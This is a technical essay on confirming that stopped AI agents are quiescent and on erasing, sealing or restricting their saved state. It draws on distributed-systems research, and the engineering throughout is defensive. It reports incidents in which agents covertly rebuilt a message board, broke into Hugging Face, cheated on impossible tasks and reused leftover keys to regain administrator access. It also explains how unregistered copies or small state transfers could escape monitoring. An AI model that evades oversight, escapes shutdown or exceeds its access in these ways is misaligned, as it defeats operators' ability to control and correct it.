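The fourth part is needed because two providers can each truthfully report an empty queue while a message is still in transit between them. It also avoids the accident with X, Y and Z. The verifier compares identifiers instead of totals, so receiving one message cannot offset losing another.

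If the verifier knows of any live item, the answer is *not quiescent*, even if other reports are missing. If it knows of none but a report is missing, outdated or contradictory, the answer is *indeterminate*. Only complete and consistent evidence gives *quiescent*. Repeated attempts, a majority vote or an agent's own assurance cannot improve the answer. *Not quiescent* means that a known item still has to be shut down, while *indeterminate* means that the gaps or conflicts in the evidence have to be resolved.

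### Seventeen test cases and an opaque provider

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 ended as expected. In the most informative cases, a worker had already scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it. With cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the cancellation request, but the effect still went through in both runs. Retiring the grant without a fence also let the effect through. When the researchers retired the grant and added a fence, the service refused the identical effect in both runs. It also refused after a restart, and when the request came from a process that had opened the ledger before the stop.

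Eleven of the 17 cases ended in a verdict: six quiescent, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. The rest covered the cancellation baseline and individual rules, such as the ban on reopening a closed handoff. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered, even though they had recomputed the digital fingerprints so that the changes could be detected only from the content.

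The effects were harmless entries in a local file, and no real provider took part. The results are good evidence that the rules work together as intended, but whether a bank or a cloud company could supply the reports is still unknown.

An operator cannot confirm a stop if a provider offers no trustworthy way to query its pending work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Such a provider may have dropped the agent's request or may carry it out tomorrow, and everything the operator can observe is the same in both cases. A method that returns *quiescent* in the first case must also return it in the second, where it is wrong. The only safe result is *indeterminate*, and one such provider is enough to prevent a positive result for the whole stop. An operator who wants to be able to confirm a stop therefore has to check what a provider offers before letting an agent use it.

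### Why a receipt for a revocation is not enough

Providers that do send confirmations may confirm too little. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, follow a revocation through six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every *gateway*, a program that checks an agent's calls to its tools, enforces it.
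6. No forbidden effect occurs during a set period.

A system that reports success at the fourth stage can be wrong. In the main experiment, two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, and a firewall rule cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation. Of the 225 test calls, 112 went to the gateways behind it. Those gateways accepted all 112, and separate checks of the files and the database confirmed that every one took effect. The result was the same in 60 repetitions across two deployments. No call took effect when the connection was intact or after the researchers had restored it. About half the calls got through because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so that share does not indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

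A live agent running GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, showed the same gap. The researchers revoked its authority just after its first tool call. Across 20 runs with working gateways, it made 31 further calls, and the gateways blocked them all. Across 20 runs in which the revocation did not get past the receiver, it made 344 further calls and caused 145 changes.

Sending the revocation by a second route would not necessarily have helped, because the identity server treated the acknowledged message as delivered and had nothing to resend. The server has to base retries on missing confirmations from the gateways.

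A revocation can be incomplete even when every gateway has confirmed it. Liu and colleagues compared three rules for judging whether a revocation was complete, using eight scenarios. Only one scenario had a complete revocation. A rule that relied on the receiver's storage accepted all eight as complete. A rule that relied on gateway confirmations accepted six, including some in which a forbidden effect had already taken place. The rule that also required evidence about effects accepted only the complete one. The researchers designed the scenarios, so the counts are not error rates.

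Their positive answer applies only to the listed gateways, the listed calls and the chosen period. If no effect occurs for ten minutes, one could still occur in the eleventh. If Zhu and Wang's fences work, they support a claim about the future, and watching for effects is a way to test whether they work.

### The running example from 02:00 to 04:05

Suppose the operator's list covers the second provider, the customer's server, the payment service, the scheduler and the credential issuer, and all of them support the protocol.

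| Time | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 02:01 | The payment service and the second provider have put up fences. The 03:00 job is still active. | Not quiescent |
| 02:05 | The scheduler has disabled the job. The payment service has issued receipts for the queued payment and for the one B ordered at 02:00:01. The customer's server has not reported. | Indeterminate |
| 02:15 | C's credentials have expired, but the operator does not know what the customer's server accepted before then. | Indeterminate |
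| 04:00 | The link returns, and the customer's server puts up its fence. | Indeterminate |
| 04:05 | The customer's server has sent a complete report, including C's file change at 02:05, and every handoff matches. | Quiescent |

The expiry at 02:15 prevents C from doing anything new on the customer's server under its old credentials, but it doesn't produce the list of what C did earlier, so the answer has to wait until the link is back. If the link never came back, the answer would stay *indeterminate*.

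The queued payment could still go out at 04:30, after the verifier has returned *quiescent*, unless the payment service checks the credential again. To stop it, the operator must cancel the payment separately with the service.

Zhu and Wang assume that nobody can pass on authority under the old grant after it is retired, because every handoff goes through the ledger. C cannot reach the ledger between 02:00 and 04:00, but it might still be able to give a task to another program on the customer's server. The answer at 04:05 is reliable only if that server rejects handoffs that are not recorded in the ledger.

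D may still be running at 04:05 and able to post on the public website, which is not on the operator's list. If so, the list was incomplete and the protocol's proof does not apply to the stop.

### Copies that nobody registered

All these methods need a complete list of participants, and every participant must report truthfully. Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm wrongly reports that all activity has ended if D signals that it has finished but keeps working. Message counting fails if a process reports the wrong totals. Zhu and Wang assume a complete register of providers and channels, and their proof does not cover a provider that fabricates its reports.

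An operator can catch some false reports by checking effects independently, as the gateway researchers did when they read the files and the database directly. If a payment gateway reports that it refused every request after 02:00:02, the operator can check this against the bank's statement.

An unregistered copy is harder to deal with because it may leave no trace in the operator's evidence. Suppose D copied itself to a rented server at 01:30, and the copy has since contacted nobody on the operator's list. Every counter, receipt, fence and signed report is the same as if D had never made the copy. A procedure that uses only this evidence will give the same result in both cases, so if it rules out a copy when none exists, it will also rule one out here. More reports from the same participants or stronger signatures cannot help.

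A *quiescent* answer can be correct even while such a copy exists, because the copy cannot use the retired grant at the fenced services no matter when it runs. But it can still use a key that D found in a log file, an account of its own, or a service that requires no permission. The claim about effects therefore covers only the retired grant at the fenced services.

### What a search can show

An operator who cannot prove that there is no copy can still look for one. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a copy exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find it. If p is the probability before the search and d is the chance that the search would find an existing copy, the probability afterwards is

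p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 10% and d = 80%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. A second, independent search of the same quality lowers it to about 0.4%. But if both searches cover only the operator's own network, both will miss any rented server, and the second adds almost nothing.

One kind of search is an *inventory of compute*, in which the operator lists every machine it owns or rents and compares the programs running there with those it has authorised. A copy with its own weights usually needs a GPU, which is hard to hide if the list is well kept. If a copy uses a company's model, any calls it makes through the operator's account after the stop should appear in the company's usage records. The inventory misses copies on machines that belong to others, including any that an agent has broken into, and copies that pay for a model through their own accounts.

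Records of outgoing traffic can reveal a copy as it is sent. Sending 52 GiB of weights would fill a 100-megabit-per-second connection for about 75 minutes, which most monitoring would detect. But an agent that can get its weights elsewhere may need to send only about 50 MB, which looks like the agent's ordinary traffic.

In a tightly closed environment, traffic records can rule out a copy. If meters cover every route out of D's machine and show that, apart from calls to its model, D has sent only 100 KB since it started, it cannot have sent out a conversation of 4 MB, even compressed. It could still have sent a short summary for another agent to work from. The operator has to install the meters before D starts and keep them out of its reach. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose separating markets of AI agents from the open internet and letting agents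 obtain outside data only through approved gateways. This would make metering easier, because the operator would know the routes out in advance.

The fences also provide evidence after the stop. If a request with an old credential reaches the payment service at 05:00, the service refuses it, and the operator learns that something is still trying to act. The request may be a delayed message, or it may come from a forgotten script or a surviving copy. Its source address gives the operator a place to start looking. A copy that avoids the fenced services leaves no such trace, and neither does a checkpoint on a disk, which needs no GPU and sends no traffic until somebody loads it.

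## Erasing saved state so that it does not come back

Suppose all four agents in the running example had been running for ten hours when the operator ordered them to stop. If the platform saved a checkpoint of each agent every ten minutes in two regions, it would have written 480 copies, and most agent software keeps such copies until somebody deletes them. Any of the 480 could restart an agent. One command may be enough to delete them all, but replicated storage automatically replaces missing copies, and this process can also restore copies that were deleted on purpose.

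### Deletions that undo themselves

*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers and colleagues, 1987) describes this problem in a database that Xerox kept on several hundred machines. Pairs of machines regularly compared their contents to spread updates, and each copied whatever it lacked from the other. If a machine simply removed an item, it would copy the item back at its next comparison, because a deleted item looks the same as one the machine never received.

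The remedy is to replace the deleted item with a *death certificate*, a small, timestamped record of the deletion. The certificate spreads like any other data. When it reaches a machine with an older copy of the item, that machine removes the copy.

Death certificates take up space, so the machines eventually have to discard them. They could wait until every machine has the certificate, which a protocol based on Chandy and Lamport's snapshots can establish. But in a network of several hundred machines, one is often down for hours or days, and the others would have to wait for it. A simpler rule is to discard certificates after a fixed time, such as 30 days, but then deleted data can come back from a machine that has been out of contact for longer.

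Demers and colleagues extend the period with *dormant* certificates. Every machine keeps a new certificate for a time τ₁. After that, only r randomly chosen machines keep it, for a further time τ₂. If an old copy of the item turns up at one of them, that machine wakes the certificate and sends it to everyone again. With n machines, this takes the same space as keeping every certificate everywhere for a time τ if

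nτ = nτ₁ + rτ₂, so τ₂ = n(τ − τ₁)/r.

For 300 machines, a 30-day budget, a τ₁ of 15 days and four holders, τ₂ is 1,125 days, so the same disk space covers about three years instead of one month. But holders can fail. By the time half of all machines have permanently failed, the chance that all four holders are gone is 2⁻⁴, or about 6%. Using ten holders reduces that chance to 0.1% but shortens τ₂ to 450 days.

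A machine that reactivates a certificate has to keep its original timestamp. Suppose an operator stops an agent in March and authorises a new version under the same name in May, and a March checkpoint turns up in July. If the machine replaced the certificate's timestamp with a July one, the machine would also delete the legitimate May version. Each certificate therefore has two timestamps. The original determines which copies it cancels, and the second determines how long it stays in circulation.

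### A storage node that comes back on day 12

Current databases use the same method. Cassandra, a widely used database, calls the record of a deletion a *tombstone*. According to Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones*, the default retention period is ten days. After that, Cassandra can discard the tombstone during *compaction*, its routine merging of data files. Queries ignore the deleted item as soon as the tombstone is in place, but the data can stay on the disk until compaction removes it. Someone with access to the disk might therefore still recover a deleted checkpoint.

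Suppose the operator keeps A's checkpoint on three Cassandra nodes, and one of them loses its connection just before the stop.

| Time | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 01:55 | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Checkpoint, then goes offline |
| Day 0, 02:05: the operator deletes the checkpoint | Tombstone | Tombstone | Checkpoint, offline |
| Day 11: compaction has run | Nothing | Nothing | Checkpoint, offline |
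| Day 12: node 3 returns and a repair runs | Checkpoint | Checkpoint | Checkpoint |

A *repair* compares the replicas and fills in whatever is missing. On day 12 it finds a checkpoint on one node and no record of its deletion on the other two, so it copies the checkpoint to both. If node 3 had returned on day 6, the repair would have copied the tombstone to it instead.

Deleted data comes back often enough that IBM's *Data Resurrection in DSE and Cassandra* treats it as a standard fault. DataStax's *How is data deleted?* advises administrators to repair each node after it recovers, and to repair every table at least once per retention period for tombstones (deletion markers). Cassandra also has a setting that keeps tombstones until a repair has covered the data. If a node has been away longer than the retention period, the safest course is to wipe it before it rejoins.

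A stop order should never expire. Databases discard tombstones, their markers for deleted data, to save space, but stop orders can be kept because a million of them at 100 bytes each would take up only 100 MB. If the operator's recovery service checks a permanent record of stop orders, it will refuse to load the checkpoint that reappears on day 12, though someone could still copy that checkpoint from node 3 and load it elsewhere.

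### Destroying the key instead of the copies

A tombstone also has no effect on backup tapes in a warehouse. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) proposed a way to erase a file from every tape without mounting any of them. This method, called *cryptographic erasure*, encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. To erase the file, the system destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten copies.

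The difficult part is looking after the keys. Without a backup of the keys, one disk crash would make every tape useless, but a backup of the keys would let someone recover a key after its deletion. Boneh and Lipton's system handles this as follows:

1. At every backup, the system generates a new *master key*.
2. It encrypts the file that holds all the other keys with this master key, and writes only the encrypted version to tape.
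3. It stores the new master key away from the tapes and destroys the previous one, so that nobody can read the older backups of the key file.

A deleted key can still be recovered from the latest backup until the next backup replaces the master key. With daily backups, an erasure can take up to 24 hours to become permanent.

The system can also replace a file's key on a schedule and keep only the few most recent keys. If the agent platform used a new key for every checkpoint and kept the last three for each agent, only 24 of the 480 copies would be readable at 02:00. The operator could make those unreadable too by destroying twelve keys.

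Radia Perlman's *File System Design with Assured Delete* explains that protecting data against disasters means making many copies in different places, which makes the data hard to delete. Encryption reduces the problem to keeping a key safe and then destroying every copy of it, which is still difficult. Perlman proposes leaving that job to a specialised third party that needs only minimal trust.

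Cryptographic erasure is now an established method. It is part of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST. In the July 2025 draft of that guidance, NIST notes that the method usually takes a fraction of a second and may be the only workable one for cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical disks. The draft also sets conditions:

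- The owner encrypted all the data, including any virtual copies, before storing it. Encrypting a disk later does not reliably cover what was already there.
- The owner can destroy every copy of the key, or of another key that protects it.
- If anyone has backed up the key or deposited it with a third party, the owner knows how and where they kept it.

The last condition matters for agents because cloud platforms often keep keys in a separate service. The changes that NIST (2025) lists for the final version include a clarification of when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

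Destroying the keys at 02:00 would not make every copy of D's state unreadable. A running copy of D has already decrypted its state, and any checkpoint that D wrote to its own disk may never have been encrypted. The model provider's logs may also contain the whole conversation. Boneh and Lipton's system had a similar gap, because a file lost its protection when a user copied or moved it.

### Storage that the operator does not control

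Some designs rely on other people's machines to discard the key. In *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009), a message becomes unreadable after a set time without any action by its owner. The software encrypts the message with a random key, splits the key into shares, and scatters the shares over a large public network of volunteers' computers that store small pieces of data for one another. These computers routinely discard old data, and once enough shares are gone, nobody can reassemble the key.

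Within months, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues broke the system in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010). In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker joins a network under many identities. Joining this network cost almost nothing, so an attacker could pose as many volunteers and save the shares before they expired. Vanish's designers added defences that made the attack much more expensive, but the owner of a message still could not tell whether someone had carried it out.

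Vanish relied on expiry, as leases do, but a lease is enforced by the service it gives access to. When an agent's lease on a payment service expires, the service refuses the agent's next request, whatever the agent has stored. Anyone who saved a share of a Vanish key in time, however, can use it later without permission. An operator can therefore put a time limit on access to a service it controls, but not on information that has been copied to someone else's disk.

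Nobody can recall released weights. Once a developer has published a model such as Kimi K3, removing the download page only prevents new downloads from that page. The developer has no list of existing copies and can't make them unreadable by destroying an encryption key, because people downloaded the weights unencrypted. Carrying out a stop order for an agent built on such a model can erase the agent's conversation, memory and files, but the model will remain available to anyone who wants to build another agent.

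### A message board that came back

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how work can continue after a clean-up even if nobody restores a checkpoint. During training and tests of their hacking skills, the agents found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
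|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on what becomes a shared message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume, using a rebuilt service |
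| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report all work with the main model's family shut down and its weights locked down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
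| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still in use and shuts it down |

The second board grew quickly. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI.

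OpenAI's own test runs had launched all these agents, and the agents passed messages, tools and findings to one another but not copies of themselves, so this was not self-replication. An operator planning a stop mainly needs to know what survived the clean-up of 5 July.

The model's training may be one reason the message board came back. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board used an internal research model it had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI also found that some of its models had learned during training to use improvised channels, and that success had reinforced the habit. It concludes that this probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents. If so, part of what the operator wanted to remove was in the model's weights, and erasing every message would not have removed it.

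But the agents may not have needed the earlier experience. The rebuilt service still let them see traces of one another's activity, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR found that agents with such tasks usually began by looking for ways to cheat, and came across the other agents while doing so. Both explanations could be true, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

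Work also passed between agents without any checkpoint. About ten hours after the main board appeared, an agent with the same task as the board's founder joined, and the founder gave it a dossier of the research so far. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents left scripts that others could use to continue their work. Deleting the founder's checkpoints after it shared the dossier would have erased its exact state, but the agent that received the dossier could still have continued the project.

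Leftover files caused trouble again on 19 July, when agents in a separate run with a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to regain administrator access. After stopping an agent, the operator must therefore make sure the erasure covers every shared store the agent could write to, as well as its own checkpoints. The operator must also replace any secret the agent could have copied there.

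The last date in the table shows how hard it is to list every version of a model, even inside one company. OpenAI was searching its own machines for versions of its own model, and it found another version six days after its teams had reported the family shut down.

### What erasure destroys

Nextgov reported that OpenAI deleted the first message board, while OpenAI's later report says it took the service offline and preserved its storage. The difference matters because erasing an agent's state also erases the evidence of what it did. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, which helped both companies realise that they might be investigating the same attack. METR based its findings on the saved messages and about 1,300 transcripts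 of agents' work.

Investigators can delete an ordinary program and keep its logs. This is harder with an agent, because its transcript is both the main evidence and the main part of a checkpoint. Removing credentials from the transcript makes it safer to keep, but a new agent that reads it could still continue the old one's work.

The operator may also have no legal right to erase saved state. NIST's draft advises US agencies to consult their records officers before destroying anything, because federal law requires agencies to keep certain records. A court may order a company to preserve evidence after an accident.

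Erasure also makes a mistaken stop permanent. If the operator learns at 09:00 that the alarm was false, the agents can resume from an intact checkpoint without losing their ten hours of work. If the checkpoint has been erased, they have to start again and may repeat payments and messages that the first agents already sent.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for safety, because a model that expects permanent deletion may have more reason to resist being replaced.

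A promise to keep a model's weights seldom conflicts with an order to stop an agent. The weights of a public model serve millions of conversations, and keeping them does not preserve one particular agent's memory or files. The promise does conflict with the order when the operator wants to stop the model itself, as OpenAI did in July. OpenAI moved that model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Its report does not describe deleting the weights.

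### Sealing state under several keys

OpenAI did something close to *sealing*, in which the operator keeps an encrypted copy but makes it hard for any one person to open. A stronger version splits the key among several independent parties, so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it. Boneh and Lipton suggested this kind of split for their master keys.

| | Delete every copy | Destroy every copy of the key | Seal under a split key |
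|---|---|---|---|
| Covers copies that nobody has found | No | Yes, if encrypted from the start | Yes, if encrypted from the start |
| Investigators can read the state later | No | No | Yes, if enough holders agree |
| The agent can resume after a mistaken stop | No | No | Yes, if enough holders agree |
| Main way to fail | A missed copy or a returning replica | A surviving copy of the key | Too many holders collude, or too many lose their shares |

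The number of holders needed to open the seal determines which failure is more likely. Suppose five parties each hold one share. During storage, each has a 5% chance of leaking its share and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Shares needed to open | Chance that enough shares leak to open it | Chance that nobody can open it any more | Holders who must destroy their shares to erase the state |
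|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2 |

Four of five is probably better for an agent that did serious damage, because losing the evidence would be less harmful than an unauthorised restart. Two of five may be enough for an agent that the operator stopped as a precaution and expects to need again.

A sealed checkpoint can still be erased later, but erasure is permanent. With a threshold of four, any two holders can make the key unrecoverable by destroying their shares. This works only if they do destroy them, which an outsider cannot confirm, just as users of Vanish could not confirm that volunteers' computers had discarded their shares. But the operator can bind the holders by contract, and because it chooses them, for instance a court, an auditor and a regulator, an attacker cannot join the group under many false names.

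A seal is also more useful if nobody can open it secretly. Blaze (1996), in *Key Escrow without Escrow Agents*, proposed spreading shares over a large network so that anyone could request the archived data but would find it hard to keep the request secret. For a stopped agent, such a request would warn outsiders that someone was trying to bring it back. A small group of named holders can get much of the same benefit by publishing every request before acting on it.

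In the running example, a sensible operator would seal the 24 readable checkpoints at 02:00 and destroy its own copies of their keys as soon as the holders had confirmed their shares. It would keep the stop order permanently and ask the holders to destroy their shares once the investigation and any legal duty to keep records had ended. If investigators decrypt a checkpoint before then, they should do so on a machine with no outside connection, because the seal does not protect copies of a decrypted checkpoint.

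## Limiting what an agent can save and where it can send it

After a stop, the operator has to seal, erase or search for every copy of the agent's state. Limits set in advance can reduce the number of copies and the places they can be sent. Many of these limits also make an agent less likely to survive a crash, so operators have a reason not to adopt them.

### Checkpoints that the platform writes

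An agent that writes its own checkpoints chooses what they contain and where they go. The platform can instead save the agent's state from outside the sandbox, to storage that the agent's commands cannot reach. Some cloud products already work this way. *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a runtime that preserves an agent's files when the agent stops and resumes.

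This protection is strongest if the harness also runs outside the sandbox, because no command run inside the sandbox can then copy the conversation. The model would have to write it out again, which would take 2.8 hours for a million tokens at 100 tokens a second. But it could write a 5,000-token summary in 50 seconds, and another agent could continue much of the work from that. The platform cannot forbid such summaries without forbidding the agent to write files, and the next checkpoint of the workspace will include them.

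### Checkpoints that expire

AWS advises developers to delete checkpoints when a task completes and to give every checkpoint an expiry time. A stopped agent never completes its task, so its checkpoints are deleted only when they expire. Developers choose the expiry time, and most of the agent systems that Wu and colleagues compared have no expiry by default.

A short expiry can destroy legitimate work. If an agent waits three days for a person to approve something, a checkpoint that expires after 24 hours would be gone by then. The platform can avoid this by extending the expiry every few hours for each agent that has no stop order. In the running example, the checkpoints of all four agents would then disappear by about 02:00 the next day even if nobody deleted them. But if the extensions failed for a whole day, healthy agents would lose their saved state too.

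Other copies of a conversation may last longer than an agent's checkpoints. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's own risk report, Anthropic is moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models. The company wants to examine many requests together because a cyberattack may consist of requests that each look harmless. Some customers object, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. An operator's checkpoints may therefore expire after a day while a customer still holds the same conversation weeks later.

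### A key that requires a check for a stop order

Expiry takes time, and an operator may want every saved copy to become useless at once without losing it. The platform can encrypt each checkpoint and leave the key with a separate service. A restore then works as follows:

1. The recovery service asks the key service for the checkpoint's key.
2. The key service looks for a stop order that covers the agent or any of its ancestors.
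3. If it finds none, it registers the new copy in the same indivisible step and releases the key.
4. If it finds one, or cannot read the record, it refuses.

This covers encrypted copies that the operator has lost track of. Unlike cryptographic erasure, it lets the agent resume after a mistaken stop, but neither method affects an agent that is already running.

If the key service fails, agents that crash have to wait, but the rest keep working. If each agent crashes once every 20 hours on average, a one-hour outage of the key service would delay about 5% of them, whereas a one-hour outage of a lease issuer would halt every agent with a 15-minute lease. A key service outage therefore causes modest disruption, yet Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism in the systems they reviewed that rechecks outside conditions, such as a stop order, before a restore.

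### Hardware that rejects old state

Releasing a key also requires trusting the machine that receives it, since an administrator there could copy the key. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the program, a process called *attestation*. The key service can check this signature and release keys only to an approved recovery program in an enclave.

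An enclave still depends on its host for storage, and the host can give it an old checkpoint. The defence is a *monotonic counter*, a number that hardware can raise but never lower. Each time the enclave saves, it raises the counter and seals the new value inside the checkpoint. It loads only a checkpoint whose value matches the counter.

Applied to the stop of agent A at 12:07, the values might be:

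| Time | Event | Counter | Value in the newest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:50 | Checkpoint | 70 | 70 |
| 12:00 | Checkpoint | 71 | 71 |
| 12:07 | Stop order raises the counter without saving | 72 | 71 |
| 12:08 | Recovery service tries to restore A | 72 | 71, refused |

Without the extra counter increase at 12:07, the 12:00 checkpoint would load because it is the newest. Counters block only outdated checkpoints, so a stop order has to make the newest checkpoint outdated too, by increasing the counter.

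*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites several systems built to prevent stale restores, including Memoir (2011), ROTE (2017) and Nimble (2023). Their main difficulty is crashes, because if a machine fails after it raises the counter but before it writes the checkpoint, the newest checkpoint looks out of date. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the protected program cannot distinguish such a crash from an attack. Some designs recover by repeating the last operation, but that works only if the operation always gives the same result. An agent platform that did this would also need a log of the model's replies.

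PALÆMON, the service described in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), compares its saved version number with the counter at startup and exits if they differ. If they match, it raises the counter before accepting any request, and the two numbers match again only after an orderly shutdown. A second copy started in the meantime finds a mismatch and exits, which prevents a fork. The original would also fail to restart after a crash, which would make an agent less reliable but easier to stop.

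The speed and wear limits of hardware counters matter little for agents that save every ten minutes. *Trust Management as a Service* reports that Intel's counters allow at most 20 increases a second and wear out with constant use, and *CRISP* (2024) calls them impractical and favors a longer-lasting counter found in some storage chips. But 20 increases a second would be enough for 12,000 such agents, and one agent would use about 53,000 increases a year, a number that a busy database could use in 44 minutes.

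A counter in one machine also ties the checkpoint to that machine. This stops a thief from restoring the checkpoint elsewhere, but it prevents recovery if the machine is destroyed. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) mentions ROTE's alternative, which keeps the counter in several remote enclaves. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) instead moves the counter's value along with the program, and the program terminates if the new machine does not load the value correctly. To keep a stopped agent from resuming this way, whoever approves the move would also have to check for a stop order.

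These systems were designed for databases, cloud services and small devices, so an operator would have to adapt them to agents. Suitable hardware may also be hard to find. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that commercial enclaves rarely offer such counters, and adds them in software. It also guards against someone reinstalling an outdated version of a program to open state sealed under that version. An operator who adds a stop check to its recovery service needs the same protection, because otherwise someone could reinstall an older version that lacks the check.

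### Machines that leave nothing behind

An agent can run on a machine that the platform creates for one task and destroys after, say, 30 minutes. If the machine has no writable disk, it leaves no forgotten scripts or private checkpoints. If D's machine started at 01:45, the platform would destroy it at 02:15 even if no stop message arrived.

This works only if the host takes no snapshots and the agent cannot write to shared services. A read-only disk would not have removed the notes that OpenAI's agents left in a shared package service. Work that lasts longer than the machine also needs storage somewhere else. In practice, the platform stores that state, which at least gives the operator one place to check for stop orders.

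### The arithmetic of a bandwidth cap

A cap on outgoing bandwidth, or *egress cap*, limits how fast data can leave a network. The time a transfer takes is its size divided by the rate. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 10 megabits a second it needs

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

| What leaves the network | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
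| 1 TB of private weights | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 52 GiB of weights (Qwen3.8-27B) | 5.2 days | 12 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 50 MB of agent state | 6.7 minutes | 40 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1 MB task record | 8 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

A cap on transfer speed gives defenders time to notice a theft but doesn't stop one that they miss. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for detecting an intrusion. At 10 Mbit/s, a terabyte would get out in about nine days, so defenders who took ten would need a slightly lower cap. The cap also has to apply to all routes combined, because ten routes at 10 Mbit/s each would let the terabyte out in 22 hours. A thief could also shrink the weights first. Qwen3.8-27B's compact format takes up 56% of the model's usual size, and the same saving would reduce the nine days to about five.

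No practical bandwidth cap can stop an agent's own state from being sent out. Keeping 50 MB from leaving within a day would require a cap of about 4.6 kilobits a second, and at that rate one request containing a megabyte of conversation would take 29 minutes to reach a hosted model. Once the state is out, the agent may be able to run on the same model through another provider, even if the model is closed. Anthropic's models, for example, are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. Bandwidth caps therefore protect private weights, but they do little against an agent that can reach the same model from somewhere else.

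For the small state, restricting where it can be sent works better than restricting how fast. The operator allows connections only to a list of approved addresses. An approved address that stores text can still hold a copy, and the list works only if the network enforces it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured outside test environment gave them a route to the internet. An easy precaution is to test the boundary automatically. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report for its Mythos Preview model mentions tests that check whether traffic can pass between machines that should be isolated from each other.

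### Caps in use at Anthropic

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the model weights out before being detected, even after breaking deep into its systems. To do this work, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

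Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists the caps first among ten notable controls. Their stated purpose is to make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Other controls on the list block anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, require a second employee to approve access, and make privileged cloud users log in again every hour. The list is about weights and does not mention the state of individual agents.

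The April report considers whether Mythos Preview could copy its own weights out. It rates the weight protections, together with sandboxing and monitoring, as only a "weak" mitigating factor. The company relies more on its evidence that the model is unlikely to try, and on its view that an escaped copy could do only limited harm. The protections also do not cover state attackers or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. An agent that maintains those systems could have much the same access as those insiders, and the report acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive access.

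The August report includes the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, but caveats on six of them were withheld from the public version, which does not identify the six. None of these documents gives the cap's rate either, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

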